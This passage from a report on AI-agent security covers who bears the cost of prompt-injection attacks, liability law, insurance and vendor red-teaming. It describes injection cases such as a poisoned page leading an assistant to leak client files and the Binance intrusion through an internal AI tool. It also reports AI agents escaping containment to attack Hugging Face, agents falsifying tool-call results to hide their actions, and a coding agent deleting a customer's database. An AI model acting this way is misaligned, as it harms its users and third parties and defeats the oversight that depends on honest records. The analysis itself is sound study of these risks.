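Cline paid to revoke the token, publish a clean version and investigate. Its users lost time checking and cleaning their machines. The real cost is unknown, but to use invented figures, if each download took half an hour of work by a developer who costs $80 an hour, the total would be $160,000. That is $40 per download, too little for anyone to sue over. The cost was low mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, when the same access could have delivered a program that stole passwords.

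### Binance and the AI tool in the middle

The Binance thieves needed five months. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give the sequence from the exchange's own report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
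2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that didn't exist. The "coding test" contained malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On October 29, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

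The script moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours.

Binance pledged to repay every affected customer. By October 31 it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) credits most of the early freezing to Tether and Circle, which issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar. About $2.85 billion had been frozen by early November. If Binance recovers all of that, it will still have lost about $3.45 billion, plus the cost of the new detection systems it has promised.

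It's unclear how much the AI tool contributed to this loss. The security executive Ori Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps "required a model". Binance's published account doesn't establish whether the attackers used a prompt injection or gave orders from the stolen computer to a tool that was allowed to reach other machines. The second would be misuse of an agent's permissions, and training the model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't have prevented it.

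Suppose the attackers would have had a 60% chance of success without the tool and an 80% chance with it. The tool would then have added 20 percentage points to the chance of a $6.3 billion loss, or about $1.3 billion in expected harm. If the attackers could have reached the two developers just as easily by sending them another infected file, the tool would have added nothing. Neither the full $6.3 billion nor zero is therefore a good entry in a list of losses from AI features.

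### Where the costs landed

| Case | Users | Deployer | Third parties | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No known loss | No known loss | Aim's research | Microsoft's repair |
| Payment scam | About $3 per payment, if any agent paid | No known loss | Zscaler's investigation | No known cost |
| Cline | Checking computers and removing OpenClaw | Cline's repair and investigation | No known loss | No known cost to the maker of the sorting agent's model |
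| Binance | Suspended withdrawals; stolen funds repaid | Up to $6.3 billion, less whatever it recovers | Tether's and Circle's work to freeze funds | No known cost |

Cline counts as the deployer here because it used the hijacked agent in its own work, although it is a vendor to the developers who installed the bad package.

Binance could afford to repay its customers and had a strong reason to, since an exchange that doesn't repay lost money may lose its customers. A small accounting firm whose assistant leaked every client's tax records might not have the money to compensate them. The table also omits third parties whose losses nobody has connected to an attack, which is usually the case for people whose data leaks.

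### What the contracts promise

A deployer that wanted its vendor to share the loss would first have to check its contract. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

Suppose the accounting firm pays $30 a month for each of 20 employees, or $7,200 a year. If a leak causes $100,000 of harm, the cap limits the vendor's payment to about 7% of it. For a $1 million leak, the limit is 0.7%. The firm would also have to show that the vendor was liable. In the earlier testing model, a vendor that bore 4% of the harm or less did no testing. Real vendors may also lose business after an attack, which the cap doesn't limit, so their total share is higher than the contract suggests. Large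 customers can negotiate better terms.

Consumers could claim even less in 2025. OpenAI's consumer terms capped claims at the greater of twelve months of fees or $100, and Google's general terms at the greater of twelve months of fees or $200. Microsoft's consumer agreement allowed one month's fee, or $10 for a free service. In its consumer terms, Anthropic warned that Claude's actions might not work as the user intended and told users not to rely on them without checking. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, however, few participants checked closely enough to refuse it.

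Vendors offer business customers indemnities, which are promises to cover certain legal claims against those customers. The indemnities that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2023 were for copyright claims over their models' output, so they wouldn't apply if a client sued an accounting firm over leaked tax records.

Proving a claim is also difficult, because the vendor often holds the logs. Hua and colleagues add that an agent's own account may be unreliable. They cite an investigation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped containment. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Sometimes compensation depends on the vendor's goodwill. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's working database in 2025, with no attacker involved, Replit's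 chief executive publicly promised a refund. A refund covers the price of the product, which may bear little relation to the value of the lost data.

Hua and colleagues propose that the company providing an agent make specific promises and back them with money. For example, it might promise that an email assistant will write only to approved addresses, and deposit funds with an automatic payment system. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a small bond, and the provider has three days to give its logs to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the logs don't match digital fingerprints recorded during the session, the customer wins. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, much as American law did with disputed cash machine withdrawals.

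In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Detection rose to 79.8% when agents recorded approvals and other important information in a structured form. Both versions raised false alarms in about 7% of cases. But the payout is fixed in advance, so it may not match the loss. It also goes to a registered claimant in the session, which the accounting firm's client normally wouldn't be.

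### Paying the people who find the flaws

Vendors pay some outsiders bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Bounty programmes were slow to accept prompt injection. OpenAI's first, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's replies, and the company initially closed Rehberger's report on planted memories. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, covers injections that make a product take harmful actions or leak a victim's data, but not jailbreaks. Its standard maximum reward is $20,000.

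That dividing line makes some sense. A leaked mailbox has an identifiable victim, and engineers can usually close the route the attacker used, while a jailbreak may be one of thousands of wordings that work some of the time. But a researcher who finds a general way to get past a model's training may get no reward without demonstrating a specific theft, even though the general method is the more valuable discovery. Bounties also move only part of the cost of finding flaws to the vendor, and they don't compensate the victims of attacks.

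### Why insurers struggle to set a price

A firm that can't recover its losses from the vendor can try to insure against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where most coverage of AI agents is accidental, which the industry calls silent coverage. Insurers wrote their cyber, professional and general liability policies without agents in mind, so a policy may cover a hijacked agent even though the insurer never charged for that risk.

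Some insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, so a firm could lose protection at its next renewal that it never knew it had. A few insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but the terms are inconsistent. Trout and colleagues believe coverage worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast, though his co-authors include academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

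Insurers have too little data to price this risk well. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 firms for a year and none has had an agent hijacked. The true annual risk could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. If each hijacking causes a leak that costs $1 million on average, the fair premium before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000 a year per firm.

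Insurers usually solve this by starting with limited coverage and expanding it as claims come in. Trout and colleagues doubt that will work here, because the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long, and the products, attacks and uses will have changed since then.

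Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving together, because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, so that it expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below one in 500. But if all the firms use the same model and a single attack works on every one of them, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. That would leave the accounting firm uninsured for the kind of attack it can do least to prevent.

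They suggest that insurers use security tests in place of missing claims data, charging less to firms whose agents resist attack. This would give deployers a financial reason to ask for robust models. Premiums would also depend on test scores, though, and Claude Opus 5's results changed greatly between July and September when the attacker improved. An insurer would therefore need to choose the attacker used in the tests at least as carefully as it chose which firms to cover.

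### Paying without being attacked

Most organisations have lost something to the risk of attack without suffering one. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Attacks are only part of that worry, but the slowdown is still a loss to the deployer.

Supervision costs money too. Banker recommends that a human approve every financial transaction an agent makes. If an accountant spends 30 seconds checking each of 40 payments a day, that takes about 77 hours over 230 working days, or roughly $4,600 a year at $60 an hour. A careful check would take longer. Firms also pay for logs, for someone to read them, and for features they have bought and then switched off. Nobody records these costs as losses from attacks, so even a complete count of incidents will miss them.

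### Are the losses small?

Defenders of quick release can fairly argue that the confirmed losses, apart from Binance's, are tiny compared with the value of the features. EchoLeak had no known victims, the payment scam may have had none, and Cline's users mostly lost time. Businesses keep buying agents, which suggests they find the benefits worth the trouble.

Many of the people who could report an attack don't know about it or would rather not mention it, which weakens this case. Segal notes that an engineer who ran malware during a secret job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. He had no information on whether this happened at Binance. A company may fear for its reputation, and a user who lost $3 has little to gain from reporting it. Attackers also try to make agents hide their own actions, and contestants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded at this thousands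 of times.

None of this proves that large hidden losses exist. Companies can conceal a leak more easily than a theft of billions, and Anthropic thought most criminals still earned more from phishing and ransomware. But the total can change quickly. As of October 28, the known losses in these cases added up to very little. A day later, the Binance theft, which involved an AI tool, exceeded all of them combined. When a few rare events account for most of the harm, several years of small losses are weak evidence about the average.

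Comparing total benefits with total losses also leaves out who receives the benefits and who bears the losses. As in the earlier example of automatic replies, a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm can gain from a feature that costs its clients more than it saves the firm.

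## Would liability make vendors test more?

An accounting firm that bears a tenth of the harm from a risky feature has little reason to give it up, and its vendor may have less. Liability law can change that by making one or both of them compensate the clients. The amount of extra testing would depend on the legal rule and on whether a leaked tax return counts as harm, which it usually doesn't in a product liability claim against the vendor.

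### One poisoned page and three chances to stop it

Suppose an accountant asks the firm's AI assistant to look up a tax rule. A page it opens contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends a client's files to a criminal. The vendor could have tested and trained the model more, the firm could have limited where the assistant sends data, and the accountant could have checked the outgoing request.

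Some invented numbers make the legal rules easier to compare. Without precautions, each firm has a 5% chance a year of a leak that costs $1 million, or $50,000 in expected harm. The vendor's extra testing costs $2,000 per firm and prevents 60% of leaks. The limits set by the firm cost $5,000 and prevent 80%. Careful checking by 20 accountants costs $92,000, at the earlier estimate of $4,600 each. It prevents 14% of leaks, about the share of people who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If the precautions work independently, the yearly totals are as follows.

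| Precautions | Their cost | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Vendor's testing | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Firm's limits | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Testing and limits | $7,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |
| All three | $99,000 | $3,440 | $102,440 |

Under the rule of negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

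B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Economists apply the formula to each extra precaution, so that P becomes the amount by which it lowers the probability. The vendor's testing lowers the chance of a leak from 5% to 2%, which saves $30,000 for $2,000. It saves $6,000 even if the firm has already set its limits, so a vendor that skips it is negligent either way. The firm's limits pass the same test. The accountants' checks fail it, because they cost $92,000 and save at most $7,000.

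Courts rarely have numbers like these and often look at what other companies do, which would help a vendor whose rivals also test very little. Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

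Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger owner who has to pay for any injuries the tiger causes. A strictly liable vendor would spend the same $2,000 on testing as a vendor under a negligence rule with a perfectly informed court. But nobody would have to prove how much testing was enough, and the vendor would also pay for leaks that careful testing missed.

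The second difference affects which features companies offer, a point the economist Steven Shavell made about accidents in general in 1980. Suppose the feature is worth $9,000 a year to the firm. Precautions cost $7,000, so under negligence the firm and the vendor together gain $2,000 from the feature. Clients bear the remaining $4,000 of expected harm, so the overall result is a $2,000 loss. Under strict liability the companies would have to pay that $4,000 too, and they would drop the feature. Strict liability can thus lead companies to withhold a dangerous combination without a regulator having to identify it.

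Liability can also make the firm careless. If the vendor pays for every leak, the firm saves $5,000 by removing its limits, and the total cost rises from $11,000 to $22,000. A court can prevent this by making the firm pay part of the damages when it was careless.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of a harm should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. In the example, that is never the accountant. If only one party could act, it should be the firm, since its limits alone reduce the total to $15,000. But the vendor could ship the assistant with those limits on, which may be cheaper than having a thousand firms each work them out. In that case, the vendor is the better party to bear the cost of failures in robustness and default settings, and the firm the cost of failures from any permissions it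 adds.

Sharing the cost is an old idea in computer security. Schneier's *Information Security and Externalities* divides responsibility for an attack among the software company, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. These duties are sensible, but a user such as an accountant has little control over how a model interprets a web page.

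### When liability raises prices instead of security

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models three policies for ordinary software. The vendor could compensate users for losses from attacks, compensate them for the cost of installing patches, or meet a government security standard. The results depend heavily on zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

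In August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, making the vendor pay for losses performed worst of the policies compared. It didn't improve social welfare in the short run, when the software's security is fixed. In the long run, when the vendor can invest in security, it helped only if zero-day attacks were rare enough. Even when the vendor invests more, it tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product and claim for losses, and some users who would have gained from the software go without it.

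Government standards could work better than both kinds of liability when zero-day attacks were rare. When these attacks were common and patching wasn't too expensive, the best policy was for the vendor to pay part of users' patching costs. Users who don't patch endanger everyone else on the network, and a subsidy persuades more of them to patch.

Prompt injection resembles the case with many zero-day attacks, because attackers can keep writing new injections and no patch stops them all. That counts against making AI vendors pay for losses. But two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. A vendor can update a hosted AI system for everyone, so there are few patching costs to share. The model's liability policy also compensates the software's users, who chose to use it, whereas the accounting firm's clients did not choose to use the agent. If a higher price stops some firms from connecting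 client files to an agent, the clients may be better off.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum standards rather than liability. In its model, a vendor builds a general-purpose system to some level of safety, and a deployer can then raise that level. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

The simplest version, in which the companies split revenue evenly, shows how a standard can backfire. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

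| Minimum standard | Safety added by vendor | Final safety | Vendor's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Vendor must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the vendor does. A standard of 0.4 forces the deployer to make up any shortfall, so the vendor can stop its safety work and let the deployer pay for it. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no standard. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version, if the two companies share revenue, there is always some weak standard for deployers alone that makes the product less safe.

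Standards for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each gains when the other invests in safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to invest, so both benefit when the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

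The model leaves out attackers and harm to outsiders, and it assumes that customers pay more for safety, which Anderson doubted. The warning still applies to negligence law, because a lenient test of reasonable care works much like a weak standard. If courts asked only whether the accounting firm had been careful, the vendor could leave the work to the firm, including work on the AI model that only the vendor can do.

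### Europe covers deleted photos but not leaked tax returns

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. Injured people must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

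A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make it defective. The manufacturer is no less liable if a criminal exploits the weakness. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a vendor couldn't escape liability just by calling its agent experimental. No contract can cap what the vendor owes an injured person. The vendor also remains responsible for failing to provide security updates while it can still update the software.

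Manufacturers have a defence if they prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Vendors that publicly describe prompt injection as unsolved would struggle to use this defence, though they might argue that nobody could have found a particular attack.

If an update creates a hazard and changes a product's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, the law may treat the updated product as newly placed on the market. Adding a browser or memory to an assistant released before December 9 could therefore bring it under the new rules.

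But the client whose tax return leaked would probably get nothing under this directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Leaks, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't create a claim by themselves. A vendor could owe compensation if a poisoned page made its assistant delete someone's only copy of their family photos. If the assistant sent the photos to a blackmailer instead, the vendor would owe nothing unless the victim also suffered damage the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm.

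The directive doesn't cover the most likely losses, because thieves usually want to copy data or take money. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, but that doesn't help customers who have lost only money.

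The client has a better chance under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse after a hack can count as harm, and that the organisation in charge of the data must prove its security was adequate. Here that organisation is the accounting firm. If the vendor handles the data on the firm's behalf, it is liable only for breaching its own duties or disobeying the firm's lawful instructions. The firm may have to pay the client while its contract limits what it can recover from the vendor.

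Governments also have to put the directive into national law before people can rely on it against a company. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The EU's testing duties come from other laws. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test for large-scale dangers, so they could comply without checking whether an email assistant leaks one client's tax return. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Commission can fine developers that don't comply and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

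The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the accounting firm's problem more directly. It requires makers of connected products to limit their products' attack surfaces, ship them with secure default settings and test their security regularly. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, but most other duties start in December 2027. The act covers software that people install, along with the remote processing it depends on, but generally not a service that runs only on a website. It could therefore cover an assistant's desktop app but not the same assistant used in a browser.

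These testing laws can also strengthen a compensation claim. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the liability directive lets a court presume that the product was defective. A vendor that skipped required security tests could then have to prove that its product was safe. The presumption helps only with claims for damage the directive covers.

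The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir interviews Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies involved. In an October debate, Green and socialist members called for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act's fines go to the authorities, not to victims.

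### American states ask for reports

In the United States, a client could probably sue the accounting firm for careless handling of the files, but would have more trouble suing the vendor. The client has no contract with the vendor, and many states don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial loss. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the case concerned a teenager's death, not stolen data.

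A client suing in federal court must also show a concrete injury. Under the Supreme Court's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a risk of future harm isn't enough on its own to sue for damages, which is a problem for a client whose tax return has leaked but hasn't been misused. The vendor can also argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. American courts often reject that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and a vendor that measures attack success rates would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

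The first big tests of liability may come from a different kind of case, in which no outside criminal shares the blame. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own agents broke out during a test. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its models.

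In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes holding advanced AI to the strict liability that American law already imposes on activities such as blasting, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. This suits a vendor testing hacking agents better than one offering an email assistant. The doctrine traditionally covers physical harm from uncommon activities, but email assistants are common, and one that leaks tax returns does no physical harm.

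State laws on frontier AI concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A leak at an accounting firm would fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

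Publishing a framework may embarrass a developer into testing more, and an auditor can check whether the developer kept its promises. But neither publication nor auditing compensates victims, and a developer that promised few tests can easily keep its promises.

Congress could go further with the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Hugging Face attack seems to fit that description. A hijacked assistant might fit too, since its vendor didn't intend the leak, but lawyers could argue that the assistant did what its attacker intended. The bill's final wording would need to settle whether such a leak counts as unintended.

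| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Not required | Evidence for court claims | Yes, but not for leaks or purely financial loss |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Adversarial testing | Serious incidents | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Regular security tests, from December 2027 | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | No |
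| California and New York | Developers set their own | Frameworks and incidents | No |
| Illinois | Independent audits, from 2028 | Frameworks and incidents | No |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Depends on final text | Liability for unintended actions against third parties |

### Proof, criminals and small developers

Even with wider liability, victims would still have to prove their claims. Under the EU directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. When a case is too technically complex to prove in the normal way, as claims about AI may be, the victim can succeed by showing that a defect was likely. These rules help only after someone suspects that the assistant was at fault.

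Charging a vendor for a crime can be fair even though the criminal deserves more of the blame, because victims can rarely find the criminal and the vendor can make the crime harder. A stronger objection to liability is that some of a vendor's testing may only move attacks to its rivals, as a burglar alarm can send a thief next door. If half the leaks that one vendor prevents happen to another vendor's customers instead, the $30,000 saving in the example falls to $15,000. Testing that costs $2,000 is still worthwhile, but a court that counted the full saving would require too much testing.

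Small developers have a stronger complaint, because a large vendor can spread the cost of a testing team over millions of customers, while a start-up may have a few hundred. The state laws avoid this problem by applying their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes sense for disclosure, but compensation is harder to limit by size, because a leak hurts a client just as much when the vendor is small.

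Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't update every copy or see how people use them. Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage people from developing such models. The EU directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A large company that gives away a model to promote its paid services might not qualify for the exemption.

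Liability would probably slow some releases and raise some prices, as August and Tunca's model predicts. Kahn adds that it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A vendor that has to pay for a deployer's mistakes may prefer to sell the finished accounting service itself. Slower releases also make users wait longer for a feature's benefits. These drawbacks are easier to justify for features whose mistakes people can't undo.

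### A defence for vendors that test

Negligence law can even discourage testing, because a vendor's test results can be used against it in court. Suppose a vendor finds that 2% of attacks on its browser agent succeed, releases the agent anyway, and is sued by a client. The client can use that result to show that the vendor knew about the risk. A vendor that never ran the test can claim ignorance, although a court may decide that it should have known.

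A safe harbour, which protects companies from some claims if they follow certain practices, could reverse that incentive. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business that reasonably follows a recognised cybersecurity framework can use this as a defence against claims that its poor security caused the breach.

The legal scholar Jim Dempsey has proposed something similar for software. According to Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), he separates flaws that a vendor should easily have found, flaws it couldn't reasonably have found, and those in between. Vendors would be liable for the easy ones, and good development practices would protect them from claims over the hard ones. The article compares software vendors to restaurants, which can't remove every danger from food but are still liable for the avoidable ones.

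An easy flaw in an AI agent might be a published injection that still works, or a default setting that lets an assistant email client files to any address. A new attack that needed weeks of expert work might count as hard. But the line between easy and hard moves quickly. Claude Opus 5 did well against one attacker in July and badly against a stronger one in September. If a safe harbour required only the July test, a vendor that passed it would have no legal reason to run the harder one. As with insurance, the effect on testing would depend largely on who chooses the attacker.

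A complete safe harbour also leaves victims unpaid. In the opening example, clients would still bear $4,000 a year in expected harm per firm after the vendor and the firm had done everything reasonable. A narrower safe harbour could protect careful vendors from punitive damages, which American courts can add to punish especially bad conduct, but require them to compensate clients. Insurance could spread that cost, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers carry out or require adversarial testing.

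The protection should also end when a vendor adds a feature that its tests didn't cover. A good test result for an assistant that can only read mail is weak evidence of how safe it will be once it can also send mail.

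## Does testing before release find what attackers find?

A legal defence for vendors that test is worth having only if their tests find what attackers find. So far, vendors' tests have found many of the tricks that outsiders use on models, and training then makes those tricks less effective. But the tests seem to cover the software around the model less well. In two cases from 2026, Anthropic received a report of the flaw before researchers demonstrated it in public.

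### Who attacks a model before its customers do

The cheapest test replays a fixed set of known attacks. It shows whether one of them has started working again, but it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests, including one for connectors (links to outside services such as email), because recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason.

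Automated attackers such as Gray Swan's Shade and OpenAI's GPT-Red write new attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's own system, which continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

There is some evidence that automated testing finds the attacks people find. OpenAI's automated testing covered fake reasoning, the most successful trick in Gray Swan's competition. The trick worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, it worked less than 10% of the time, according to TechRepublic.

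Vendors also pay people to attack their models. Professional testers wrote the attacks for Opus 5's browsing test, in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. VentureBeat's early 2026 comparison of vendors noted that OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work on GPT-5 by over 400 outside testers, which averages about 12 hours per person.

Government institutes have a smaller part in testing for prompt injection. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's hacking ability and its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also helped build the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic used.

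In a live bounty, outsiders compete for money by attacking the new model itself, which comes closest to what happens after launch. Anthropic had run bounties for earlier models, including a week-long one for Opus 4.8, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it released the model on July 24. At launch, buyers could therefore see how Opus 5 resisted attackers who had practised on older models, but no one had yet published results from people who had studied Opus 5 itself.

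### What each vendor publishes

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four vendors disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two had measured the same thing. The table updates that comparison with results Anthropic and OpenAI published between July and September. The Google and Meta columns are current as of June.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Separate rate | Part of a combined rate | No rate | No rate |
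| Operating a screen | Separate rate | Part of a combined rate | No rate | No rate |
| Web browsing | Separate rate | No separate rate | No rate | No rate |
| Email and other tools | Separate rate for tools | Separate email test for dots | No rate | Rate for safeguards around Llama models |
| Memory across sessions | No rate | No rate | No rate | No rate |

OpenAI's disclosure has improved most. In June, VentureBeat could find only one score for GPT-5.5, measured against known attacks on connectors. OpenAI has since published results against GPT-Red and asked Gray Swan to test GPT-6 Astra. When Gray Swan had 15 attempts, its attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But these figures combine coding, screen use and tool use, so a firm that wants only an email assistant can't tell what the rate would be for that use.

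The results also came late for Sol's first customers. OpenAI added Sol's GPT-Red scores to its system card on August 3. Anthropic's July 24 card already included a test of Sol, so the model had been public for at least ten days when the scores appeared.

Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. Meta reported figures for the filters around its Llama models, which cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. Buyers could find a figure for Meta's newer Muse Spark in the July card from Anthropic, a competitor. It listed an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic.

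Smaller companies usually publish less about their testing. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no published testing by outsiders. An accounting firm choosing between specialised assistants will often have no published safety results to compare.

Even a published score may describe a different product from the one the firm buys. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's best browsing figures include safeguards from its own products, which developers don't get when they connect to the model directly. For Opus 4.8, the attack success rate in May was 0.5% with those safeguards and 31.5% without them. A company that builds its own browsing assistant on the bare model should assume the 31.5% rate until it has added and tested its own defences.

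Vendors also decide when to stop publishing a test's results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's connectors test, down from its predecessor's 0.998, so failures rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI later retired the test. Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injection, arguing that indirect injection matters more to businesses. Both decisions are reasonable, since buyers learn little from a test that every model passes, and indirect injection probably is the greater danger to an accounting firm. But a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor's models are getting worse at something needs the vendor to keep publishing results from the old test.

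### How long attacks take to appear

Outsiders often publish an attack on a new feature within days of its launch. These are the launch dates of five features and the dates of early published attacks on them.

| Feature | First launch | Early published attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | March 23, 2023, for selected users | May 14, 2023: instructions in a video transcript | 52 days |
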